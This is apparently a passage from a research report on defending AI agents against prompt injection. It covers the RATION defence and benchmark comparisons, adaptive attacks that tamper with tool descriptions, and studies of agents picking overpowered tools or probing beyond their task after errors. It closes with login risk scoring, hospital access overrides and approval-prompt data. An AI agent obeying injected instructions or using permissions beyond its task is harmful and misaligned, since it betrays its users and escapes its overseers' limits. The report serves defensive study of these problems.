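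Utility under attack, the share of user tasks completed during an attack, is measured in the same runs as the attack success rate. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's. In tests by Du and colleagues, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded in 62.5% of AgentDojo runs, and the agent completed 58.2% of the users' tasks. It therefore did both in at least a fifth of the runs. A user who receives the finished work in such a case may see no sign of the harm.

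Benign utility, the share of tasks an agent completes when it is not under attack, can differ greatly from utility under attack. Prompt Guard 2, an injection detector, left benign utility on AgentDyn almost unchanged at 66.7%, but utility under attack fell to 25.1%. Li and colleagues explain that when the detector finds an injection, it discards the tool's entire output, including the information the agent needs.

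### How RATION sets and enforces its limits

Most of RATION's developers work at Perplexity, a company that sells AI search and agents. They take the idea of limiting accumulated risk from JASON's 2004 report, but RATION doesn't estimate expected harm or combine its measurements into one risk score. It counts several kinds of activity and gives each its own limit. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, a language model sorts past user requests into a few categories, such as payments or scheduling.
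2. For each category, RATION lists every tool that agents used in past runs. It also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes, measured in tokens (fragments of words). Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs, a level that about 95% of them did not exceed.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model chooses its category and extracts any limits the user stated.
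4. During the task, ordinary code checks each tool call against these limits before it runs.

Limits taken from the request can restrict a value, such as the recipient of an email; cap a single action, such as $200 per transfer; or cap a total, such as three emails. The model that extracts them receives only the request, its category and the tool descriptions, so text in a stranger's email can't change them. If the model produces unusable limits twice, RATION continues without any limits from the request.

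RATION blocks a call that breaks one of these stated limits or uses a tool that isn't on the list, and tells the agent why. When a call would exceed a learned threshold, RATION holds it and tells the agent to reread the request and consider whether the action is necessary. The agent may then propose the same call again. Each time this happens, the threshold rises by half:

threshold after n interventions = original threshold × 1.5^n

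A threshold of 10 calls rises to 15 after one intervention, 22.5 after two, and about 76 after five. The learned thresholds are soft boundaries with no hard boundary behind them, so a persistent agent can eventually pass any of them. The injection may also have compromised the agent that reconsiders. Du and colleagues expect a product with users present to ask the user instead, but the benchmarks had no users.

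In one example, a user asks an agent to process a quote and send an acknowledgement to a named person. The quote contains an injected instruction to email the quote to an outside auditor and add the auditor to the system. RATION blocks the email because the address isn't the one in the request. The agent's other injected actions then push the number of data-changing calls over the threshold. When RATION intervenes, the agent drops those actions and finishes the user's task.

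RATION would probably protect Alice less, since she asked her assistant to reply to any urgent messages. Her request names no recipients, and RATION adds no limits that the user didn't state. Forwarding her inbox to a stranger could take a single call to a permitted email tool, and that call might not exceed any threshold.

### RATION against 13 other defences

Du and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 on the other benchmarks. The histories were attack-free runs of each benchmark's own tasks. They built RATION's policies from four fifths of the tasks and tested them on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until they had tested every task, so no task was tested with a policy built from its own runs.

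Among the rival defences, Sandwich, Instructional and Spotlighting remind the model which instructions to follow or mark outside text as data. PI Detector, Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel look for injections in what the agent reads. MELON and AttriGuard rerun steps with altered context to test whether outside text caused a tool call. CaMeL and Twin Agent keep untrusted text away from the model that acts. Tool Filter chooses the permitted tools before the task starts, while Progent and DRIFT check each call against a policy.

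The table gives percentages for the two most demanding benchmarks.

| Defence | DTap: attack success | DTap: utility under attack | DTap: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility under attack | AgentDyn: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 65.7 | 80.7 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 68.3 |
| Sandwich | 32.5 | 65.5 | 77.7 | 46.2 | 58.0 | 68.3 |
| Instructional | 32.5 | 64.4 | 76.3 | 31.7 | 52.8 | 61.7 |
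| Spotlighting | 31.3 | 63.5 | 78.0 | 47.4 | 56.9 | 73.3 |
| PI Detector | 26.3 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 38.1 | 65.3 | 80.0 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 66.7 |
| DataSentinel | 21.6 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 20.6 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| MELON | 27.8 | 55.2 | 63.2 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| AttriGuard | 26.6 | 58.0 | 70.0 | 1.7 | 35.9 | 36.7 |
| CaMeL | 28.4 | 58.3 | 68.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Twin Agent | 20.5 | 54.9 | 62.5 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
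| Tool Filter | 11.2 | 27.3 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 31.1 | 63.4 | 77.1 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| DRIFT | 29.2 | 58.5 | 67.5 | 5.4 | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| RATION | 16.5 | 69.1 | 80.4 | 1.4 | 57.3 | 63.3 |

On DTap, RATION cut attack success from 38.7% to 16.5% and left benign utility almost unchanged. Only Tool Filter stopped more attacks, but it cut benign utility from 80.7% to 29.0%. On AgentDyn, four defences had lower attack success than RATION, but none completed more than 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack. RATION's loss of benign utility there was three tasks out of 60, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

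RATION stopped practically every attack on AgentDojo and ASB. Against the undefended agent, 62.5% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 46.8% on ASB. RATION also had the highest utility under attack on both benchmarks, at 76.9% on AgentDojo and 59.0% on ASB. The closest alternatives were AttriGuard on AgentDojo, with 2.5% attack success and 70.2% utility under attack, and Progent on ASB, with 0.7% attack success and 48.0% utility under attack.

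Whether Tool Filter's extra protection on DTap is worth the lost work depends on the stakes, which the benchmarks don't measure. A simple calculation can still help. Let q be the share of tasks that someone attacks, V the value of a completed task and L the cost of a successful attack. Assume that an uncompleted task costs nothing. The expected result per task is:

(1 − q) × benign utility × V + q × (utility under attack × V − attack success × L)

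If someone attacks one task in 100, the undefended agent is worth running as long as the harm from a successful attack is less than the value of about 210 completed tasks. The limit is about 260 tasks with Tool Filter and about 490 with RATION. On these figures, Tool Filter is never the best choice, however often attacks occur, because the reduction in successful attacks doesn't make up for the lost work. The calculation treats all successful attacks as equally harmful, as the benchmarks do.

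Li and colleagues, a separate team, found much the same pattern among the older defences. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, they measured benign utility of 0% for CaMeL, 6.7% for Progent, 8.3% for Tool Filter and 30.0% for DRIFT. Progent had barely reduced the number of completed tasks in its developers' own tests. According to Li and colleagues, it struggles to assign permissions when there are many tools, and its mistakes accumulate until it blocks nearly every useful tool.

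These scores may understate CaMeL's performance. Li and colleagues attribute its failure on AgentDyn to its fixed plan, but *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn test because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. On DTap, Du and colleagues used a version that only approximates how CaMeL tracks data, and on ASB they switched off the parts that require manual configuration.

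Training the model itself can work better than an outside control. On AgentDojo with the open model Llama-3.3-70B, RATION reduced attack success to 3.4%, with 51.7% utility under attack. Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to ignore instructions in data, had 1.9% attack success and 82.2% utility. Du and colleagues attribute the utility gap to the original model, which often produced tool calls that the software couldn't read. Applying RATION to Meta SecAlign lowered attack success to 0.5%, so the two methods can complement each other.

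### Stated limits or learned risk?

Du and colleagues switched on the controls one after another to find out which ones matter. They ran these tests on AgentDyn and on DTap's Telecom domain, where agents handle phone and internet accounts.

| Controls in force | Telecom: attack success | Telecom: utility under attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
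| None | 42.3% | 80.6% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Stated limits on single actions | 17.2% | 79.3% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus stated limits on totals | 14.7% | 78.5% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Plus learned tool list | 6.4% | 77.0% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus learned thresholds | 6.4% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Limits stated in the request account for 77% of the total reduction in attack success in Telecom and 85% on AgentDyn. The learned tool list accounts for 23% and 6%. The learned thresholds, which most distinguish RATION from an ordinary set of rules, made no difference to attack success in Telecom. On AgentDyn they reduced it by another 4.5 percentage points, but utility under attack fell by 6.3 points. The thresholds might have stopped more attacks if Du and colleagues had tested them alone, because in this test they could only stop attacks that had passed every other control.

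Limits on total emails or dollars are still useful when the user states the number. On AgentDyn, such limits cut attack success from 22.4% to 9.1% without reducing utility. They work like small risk budgets but don't require an estimate of harm.

Limits based on a user's request depend on how much the request specifies. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDyn's 60 tasks by this measure. In 18 tasks the request is complete, in 30 it leaves some details open, and in 12 it doesn't even specify what the agent should do. Du and colleagues don't report results for these groups, so it isn't clear how much protection remains when a request is vague.

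RATION's results barely changed with the choice of percentile. With thresholds at the 80th percentile, the 95th or the maximum, attack success stayed between 6.4% and 6.8% in Telecom and between 1.0% and 1.4% on AgentDyn. Du and colleagues interpret this as a sign of robustness, but the thresholds hadn't stopped any additional attacks in Telecom, so changing them could have little effect there.

On AgentDyn, the 95th-percentile and maximum settings probably produce the same thresholds, so the small differences between their scores are probably noise. RATION uses the highest past value whenever a category has fewer than 20 past runs. Each group of AgentDyn tasks has only 20 requests, and the policies learn from 16 of them. If the agent ran each request once, every category falls below the 20-run cutoff.

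Sorting requests into categories, rather than using one policy per domain, reduced the attack success rate only slightly, from 7.5% to 6.4% in Telecom and from 2.1% to 1.4% on AgentDyn. Changing the language model that read the requests also made little difference, with rates in Telecom between 6.4% and 7.3% across three models.

RATION reduced attack success by 85% in telecom, but by only 57% across DTap as a whole. In the medical domain, attack success fell only from 48.5% to 39.4%, and it stayed between 33% and 45% with each of the five models that Du and colleagues tried. One likely reason is that RATION checks the agent's tool calls but not its written answers, so it can't catch an agent that reports a false diagnosis. Telecom is the only DTap domain in which Du and colleagues measured token use and tested adaptive attacks.

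### The cost in tokens

An agent with RATION used 2.17 million tokens on the Telecom tasks, a third more than the 1.63 million it used without a defence. It used 2.95 million with DRIFT and 4.29 million with Progent. RATION adds fewer tokens because it calls a language model only before the task starts. It increased token use by about 31% on AgentDyn, 53% on AgentDojo and 6% on ASB.

Du and colleagues also calculate an efficiency score by subtracting attack success from utility under attack and dividing the result by the number of tokens used. RATION scores highest on three benchmarks. Tool Filter scores highest on AgentDojo, even though its agent completed only 23.8% of tasks under attack, because an agent that stops early uses few tokens.

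### Errors without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody is attacking it. Another benchmark, Agent Meltdowns, tests how agents react to harmless failures. In the part that Du and colleagues used, a web page is missing or a service rejects requests because it has received too many. The agent may then probe other addresses or search files that the user never mentioned. Because each attempt looks reasonable by itself, these cases are a good test of limits on accumulated activity.

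The undefended agent did something unsafe in 10 of 12 runs with the missing page and in 2 of 18 with the overloaded service. With RATION, no run was unsafe in either test. DRIFT, the next best system on the missing page, had three unsafe runs in that test. Zero out of 12 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%, so RATION's result is promising but imprecise. A language model decided which runs were unsafe, whereas the main benchmarks check outcomes with a program.

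Du and colleagues credit the learned thresholds for this result, but unlike in the prompt injection tests, they didn't test each control separately. The tool list or a web address stated in the request may also have contributed. They measured task completion only in runs without errors, so the test shows that RATION stopped the agent from going too far, but not whether the agent then found an acceptable way to finish.

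### Attackers who know the defence

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can overstate protection because real attackers adapt. Du and colleagues ran two automated attacks that adapted to RATION, with up to 200 attempts per Telecom task. These attacks succeeded on 12.0% and 15.7% of tasks, compared with 6.4% for DTap's published attacks. Against an undefended agent, the success rates were 64.5% and 42.2%.

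All the successful attacks relied on tampering with the tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When Du and colleagues added a check that restores the original descriptions and reran both attacks, each succeeded on 1.2% of tasks. An organisation that lets its agents use tools from outside suppliers would need such a check.

The other defences faced the attacks that had worked best against RATION, not attacks adapted to their own weaknesses. Most still had higher attack success rates than RATION, from 24.1% to 57.2% in one test and from 14.5% to 40.4% in the other. Attacks adapted to each defence would probably raise these rates, so the tests show how well RATION resists attacks but don't rank the other defences.

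### Older models and a developer's own test

Du and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for three benchmarks because the newer GPT-5.4 made two of them too easy. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 0.0% of AgentDyn runs and 0.2% of AgentDojo runs. Li and colleagues suspect that newer models have seen these widely used attack wordings in training. RATION's near-perfect scores on the two benchmarks show that it can protect a vulnerable model, but a current model may not need protection from those attacks. On ASB, attacks on the undefended GPT-5.4 still succeeded 43.2% of the time.

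The best evidence on newer models comes from DTap, where RATION helped all five models that Du and colleagues tested. Averaged over the 14 domains, attack success fell from 58.1% to 24.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 27.3% to 13.3% with Kimi K3. Developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, and we can't tell from these results how much RATION would help them.

RATION's developers ran the comparison themselves and chose the settings for every system in it. They have published their code, so other teams can check the results. Chen and colleagues had already measured undefended GPT-5.4 on DTap, and their overall attack success rate of 40.0% is close to the 38.7% that Du and colleagues found. In Telecom, however, Chen and colleagues measured 20.8% and Du and colleagues 42.3%, although both teams used the same model and agent software. The undefended rate in Telecom, the domain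 with the most detailed tests, is therefore less certain than the overall rate.

### Learning from agents that use too much power

RATION learned normal behaviour from runs without attacks. A company's real logs could include unnoticed attacks, which would raise the thresholds and add tools to the list. Artificial histories avoid this problem but can be a poor substitute. When Du and colleagues had a language model invent the past requests, attack success rose by less than one percentage point on every benchmark, but benign utility fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB.

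Even if no past run was attacked, the learned list can include tools more powerful than agents need, because it includes every tool used in any run. If agents choose an unnecessarily powerful tool in 5% of runs, the list has a 64% chance of including it after 20 independent runs.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents use tools with more power than a task needs. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three overpowered ones, any of which can complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use the normal personnel system or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. An agent counts as over-privileged if it uses an overpowered tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

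Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Errors were the main trigger. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only five scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Safety training didn't reliably help. A Qwen model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7% after training that made it refuse far more harmful requests.

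*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated all 544 scenarios in October 2026. The table compares the seven models that both teams tested, with results from the repeat in the last two columns.

| Model | Over-privileged, original | Over-privileged, repeat | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
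|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |

The repeat confirms that models differ widely, but the count of six is less certain. DeepSeek and Llama both fell below 30%, and Llama's rate was less than a quarter of its original rate. The two teams listed the tools in different orders and ran the models on different systems, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

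The original measure also misses many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. Kimi K2.5 usually tried all three ordinary tools first, so its rate on that measure was only 18.0%, but it went on to use a powerful tool in 87.3% of scenarios. It never needed one, because each ordinary tool works on the second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it usually gave up after the ordinary tools returned errors and completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

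The repeat was also a first test of an idea from elastic least privilege. The designers of that scheme, including Parkinson, expected agents to choose less powerful tools if they could see a cost. The researchers labelled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but the agent had no budget. Over-privileged choices by Qwen3.5-397B fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels that gave a response time instead had no such effect, so the content of the labels mattered.

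On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B completed 21.5% of tasks without a powerful tool, barely more than it had without the labels. When Parkinson and colleagues also instructed it to use the least privilege and retry failed tools, that share rose to 51.1%. It still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so the agent's permissions have to block any such tool that could do serious harm.

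## Field measurements of risk-scored access for people

Risk-scored access for people has run under harder conditions than a benchmark, where researchers decide how often attacks occur and nobody suffers when a defence refuses a legitimate request. Large websites have scored log-ins for years to keep out criminals who hold stolen passwords, but customers may leave if they have to prove their identity too often. Hospitals let staff override the limits on patient records because a refusal can harm a patient. Logs from both settings show the effects of thresholds and overrides over months of ordinary work.

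### How a log-in gets its score

Risk-based log-in adds a check that the user normally doesn't notice. After the user enters the right password, the site compares the attempt with the account's earlier log-ins, mainly by network address and user agent string (a line of text giving the browser version and device type). If the attempt looks too unusual, the site asks for more proof, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Asking for a code every time would be safer, but few people choose that option. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, cite adoption rates of 2.5% on Twitter and about 4% on Facebook.

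Websites rarely disclose how they calculate their risk scores. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) was the first public evaluation, using data from LinkedIn, where Freeman and Jain worked. Observations of eight popular services in *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020) suggest that Google and Amazon used a similar score.

The score is a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the attempt's features would be if an attacker were logging in with how probable they would be if the account's owner were:

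score = p(x₁)/p(x₁ | user) × p(x₂)/p(x₂ | user) × … × p(user | attack)/p(user | legitimate)

Here p(x) is the share of all log-ins on the site that have a given feature value, and p(x | user) is the share of this user's own log-ins that have it. The last factor compares how often attackers target the user with how often the user logs in. If attackers are equally likely to target every account, this factor is the average number of log-ins per user divided by this user's number of log-ins, so people who log in rarely get higher scores.

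Suppose a user with an average number of log-ins makes 90% of them through a provider that carries 20% of the site's traffic, and 95% of them with a browser that accounts for 30% of the traffic. A normal log-in scores 0.20/0.90 × 0.30/0.95, or about 0.07. An attacker uses a provider that carries 5% of the traffic but has a 1% probability for this user, and a browser that accounts for 20% of the traffic but has a 2% probability for this user. The attacker's log-in scores 0.05/0.01 × 0.20/0.02, or 50. If the attacker copies the user's browser, the score falls to about 1.6.

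A user's first log-in from a new address would make the score infinite, because p(x | user) would be zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore reserve some probability for values they haven't seen, with more for a new address at a familiar provider than for one in a new country. Their full formula also includes reputation scores, which estimate how likely each address or browser is to be involved in abuse.

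Two thresholds turn the score into a decision to allow, ask or deny, as in the formal models. If the probabilities were exactly right, no other test could catch more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. But the probabilities are estimates, and the formula assumes that attackers don't adapt their features to the victim, which the attacker who copied the browser did.

### What the log-in studies measured

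Freeman and colleagues scored about 300,000 legitimate LinkedIn log-ins from the first half of 2015. They also scored real attacks of two kinds: attempts by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to log in with stolen passwords, and attacks on accounts that LinkedIn's security team had found to be compromised.

A rule that flags any log-in from a new country caught 99% of the botnet's attempts and flagged 3.7% of legitimate log-ins. But it caught only 6.7% of the compromised accounts, which had already got past a LinkedIn defence that looked at the country. The likelihood-ratio score caught 95% of the botnet's attempts and 77% of the compromised accounts, with a threshold that flagged 10% of legitimate log-ins. In a simulation, it caught 74% of attackers who used the victim's exact browser and an IP address in the right country.

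Two later studies measured the burden on users over longer periods. *What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021) followed 780 medical students through 9,555 log-ins to a learning website over 1.8 years. It found that most of the 247 recorded features were unsuitable and that only the network address worked on its own. The 2022 study repeated the analysis on a service run by the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, with 3.3 million users and 31.3 million log-in attempts in about a year.

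Both studies replayed real log-ins and calculated what the system would have decided, so they didn't measure how users react to the extra checks. They simulated three attackers who already have the password. A naive attacker logs in from anywhere in the world, a VPN attacker appears to be in the victim's country, and a targeted attacker also imitates the victim's location and device. The table shows how many log-ins the median user would make per extra check, over a history of 12 log-ins.

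| Attacks caught (approx.) | Telenor: naive | Telenor: VPN | Telenor: targeted | Students: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 90% | No checks | 12 | 12 | No checks |

Catching the last few attacks requires the largest increase in checks on users. On Telenor's service, raising detection of targeted attackers from 98% to 99.9% increases checks for the median user from one in every six log-ins to two in every three. The larger study found the same pattern, but its users would have faced more checks at nearly every setting.

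The figures for 12 log-ins also overstate the system's typical performance, because the average Telenor user logged in only 3.8 times. After four log-ins, catching 99% of targeted attackers required a check at every second log-in. People who logged in weekly or less often would have faced a check at almost every log-in. To give users who logged in less than monthly the same experience as daily users, Telenor would have had to lower detection of targeted attackers from 99.5% to 97%.

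Some of this burden comes from using a single threshold for everyone. Risk scores fall as a user's history grows, so a fixed threshold triggers more checks for new users. Wiefling and colleagues tested a threshold that starts high and decreases as the history grows. It still caught more than 99% of targeted attackers, and the share of log-ins at which the median user faced a check never exceeded half.

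Cruder scores were hard to adjust precisely. One common method simply counts how many features match an earlier log-in, so it can produce only a few different scores. On the students' website, a tiny change in its threshold cut detection of targeted attackers from 98% to 75%. A score for tool calls with only a few risk levels could have the same problem.

The studies had different results on whether information about past attacks helps. Without reputation scores, LinkedIn's detection of attackers who copied the victim's browser fell from 74% to 19%. At Telenor, adding attack data on addresses and browsers led to more checks for legitimate users at the same level of detection. The results probably differ because the two teams built the data differently. Wiefling and colleagues counted how often each value appeared in failed log-ins, and attackers tend to choose popular browsers, so ordinary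 users of those browsers looked suspicious too.

### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate requests. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

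In general, if π is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Catching more attacks hardly changes the result. Even if a detector caught every attack, only 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of real alarms to about 8%, and reaching 50% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%.

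The likelihood-ratio score has the same limitation, because it leaves out how common attacks are. The attempt that scored 50 in the earlier example has features that are 50 times as probable in an attack as in a normal log-in. If one log-in in 10,000 is an attack, the chance that this one is an attack is only about 0.5%.

Real attacks were even rarer at Telenor, whose security team identified 87 account takeovers among 12.5 million successful log-ins, or about one in 144,000. A threshold that caught 68 of them would have checked the median user with 12 log-ins once every six log-ins. If all users were checked at that rate, there would be about 2.1 million checks, and about one in 31,000 would involve a known attacker. Catching four more takeovers would have required a check every 1.7 log-ins, which would add about 5.2 million checks on the same assumption. If some takeovers went unnoticed,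 the share of checks involving an attacker could be somewhat higher.

Such numbers are acceptable for a website because a false alarm causes little trouble. The user types in a code and carries on, and no employee has to look at the case. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) describes a design for banks that weighs this friction against the expected financial loss before it accepts, challenges or rejects a log-in. When 99% of alarms are false, an alarm can justify a quick check but seldom a refusal. In the calculation above, automatic refusal would block 111 legitimate requests for every attack it stopped.

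False alarms add up faster for agents than for people because agents make many requests per task. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tool calls, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 63% of tasks that take 100 calls. Small benchmarks can't rule out false alarms. A defence that raises none in AgentDyn's 60 tasks could still interrupt up to about 5% of similar tasks.

### When exceptions become routine

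When in doubt, hospitals grant access, unlike most security systems, because care is unpredictable and a doctor who can't open a record may make a dangerous mistake. Røstad's *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues that clinicians must therefore be able to bypass the rules. Norwegian systems let them do so through an emergency override or a general exception for legitimate needs that the rules hadn't foreseen. Staff gave a reason, and the system logged it for later review.

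Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the logs of one hospital system. They concluded that staff used the exception route too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and many of the recorded reasons so uninformative, that nobody could realistically search it for misuse.

At the eight hospitals in Røstad's later study, staff used an exception for 17% of record accesses. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, gives monthly counts of 54,096 uses for the general exception and 67 for the emergency override. Staff mostly used the exceptions to do ordinary work that the access rules didn't fit.

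Norway tied access to decisions about care. For example, when a doctor schedules a follow-up, the colleague who will carry it out gets access to the patient's record. Hystad studied a hospital trust that introduced this system in 2012. In two months of 2013, its staff still used exceptions 33,577 times, of which 180 were emergencies. The most common reasons were quality control, questions from the patient's other clinicians and unfinished paperwork, all of which an administrator could have foreseen. Staff also complained that the exceptions were cumbersome, so the trust gave them broader standing access than it had planned.

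Routine exceptions make auditing harder because misuse no longer stands out. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which simulated the work at a large hospital, found that auditing every exception was infeasible and that checking even a few per cent would take a lot of work. The recorded reasons don't narrow the search much. Hystad cites a project at an Oslo hospital in which a third of the heaviest users of exceptions didn't consciously choose the reason they gave.

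Risk scoring can shorten the list, but it misses an unknown number of cases. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, software scored about 7.3 million record look-ups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. That is a manageable number of alarms, but in surveys that Hystad cites, 14–18% of staff admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. The surveys didn't cover the same look-ups, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, but they suggest that the software missed a great deal.

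Australia's national health record shows a different kind of misuse. According to PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*, government auditors found that monthly use of the record's emergency override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and only 8.2% of uses were for the intended purpose. Part of the rise may reflect the system's growth, since the government had begun to enrol everyone who didn't opt out. The other uses weren't necessarily snooping. *The break glass function in My Health Record*, in the nursing journal ANMJ, notes that most patients set no restrictions, so staff could have opened most records without an override. However, some uses were potential breaches, and Government News reported that nobody had notified the privacy regulator of any of them.

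### Agents as subjects of scoring

Network and device signals would do little against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still runs on its usual servers with valid credentials. They remain useful against a thief who copies an agent's access token and uses it from another machine.

Behaviour is a better signal, but using it requires stable habits and a long history. Wiefling and colleagues found that, with less than six months of Telenor's log-in history, a system set to catch 99% of targeted attackers had to check even daily users at almost every log-in. A general-purpose assistant has little routine, and its operator may replace the underlying model within six months. In RATION's tests, baselines learned from agents' own histories added little protection, which is consistent with these limits.

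The extra check is also hard to apply to agents. It works for people because a thief who has the password usually doesn't have the owner's phone. A hijacked agent still holds all its own credentials, so asking for another one wouldn't reveal the hijacking. A user or reviewer has to do the check instead, so every false alarm interrupts a person. At the error rates in the base-rate example, a million tool calls would produce about 10,000 of these interruptions.

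Hospitals can give staff broad access to records partly because staff know that someone may check the log. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, tested this deterrent at an American medical centre whose monitoring system had detected 444 employees opening records without permission. Of these, 219 received an email warning on the night they were detected. Within the seven-month study, 2% of those warned did it again, compared with 40% of the others. Culbertson's company sells such monitoring, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

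A warning would not deter a hijacked agent, but warning the person who gave the agent too much access might help. Fear of sanctions can also stop people from reading information they should read, a problem agents would not have. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5% of respondents had left such information unread at least once because the system would log it.

The shape of the threshold curve probably carries over to agents. Attacks that resemble legitimate work will be the hardest for any score to detect, so gaining the last few percentage points of detection should mean flagging much more of the agents' legitimate work. The specific numbers won't carry over, since they differed even between two websites that used the same formula. An operator would have to measure the curve on its own agents' traffic.

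Exception creep is likely to affect agents too, because it arises when the rules don't fit the work. An agent whose permissions don't match its tasks will keep asking for more, and it can ask far more often than a nurse. It will also give a fluent reason each time, which an injected instruction may have shaped. Røstad and Edsberg treated the informative reasons in their log as evidence of which needs the ordinary rules should cover. The same method could work for agents, because their tool calls are easier to log in detail. But somebody would have to check that each recurring request is necessary before making it a standing permission, since agents also repeatedly choose tools more powerful than the task requires.

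## Field measurements of agent permissions and human approval

Most accounts on large computer systems hold far more permission than they use. Parkinson and colleagues cite two measurements of this. In one, the accounts of people and programs on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Their source is a March 2023 Microsoft blog post, which drew on the company's own report on cloud permissions. Microsoft sells identity software, and the post announced new features for it, so the company had a commercial interest in a striking number.

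In the other measurement, which Koishybayev and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. A workflow is a script that runs automatically, for example to test code after each change. The figure counts every workflow with any excess permissions, so it doesn't show how much excess a typical workflow had. Neither figure measures danger, and some unused permissions exist for emergencies. Both predate the widespread use of AI agents.

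Users of agents seem to be generous with permissions too. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some commands run without asking. 5% had a rule that allows any command, and 43% had one that allows any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a program can issue commands of its own. It isn't clear whether these two percentages are of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote a rule, so between about 24% and 48% had given the agent almost free use of the command line. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

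### The approval prompt as an access control

When an agent asks before acting, the user becomes the policy decision point and the software enforces the answer. Products differ in when they ask. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the restricted mode of Google's Gemini CLI asks for approval of every action, while OpenAI's Codex asks when the agent needs to go beyond its sandbox. GitHub's Copilot CLI lets users list allowed and forbidden tools in advance. The coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a plan and later the finished code.

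Users can decide well only if the approval prompt shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run setup.py, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. The reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage, because they cover only cases where damage occurred.

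### Does a 93% approval rate mean carelessness?

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the company's figure was 97%. OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub don't appear to have published comparable rates.

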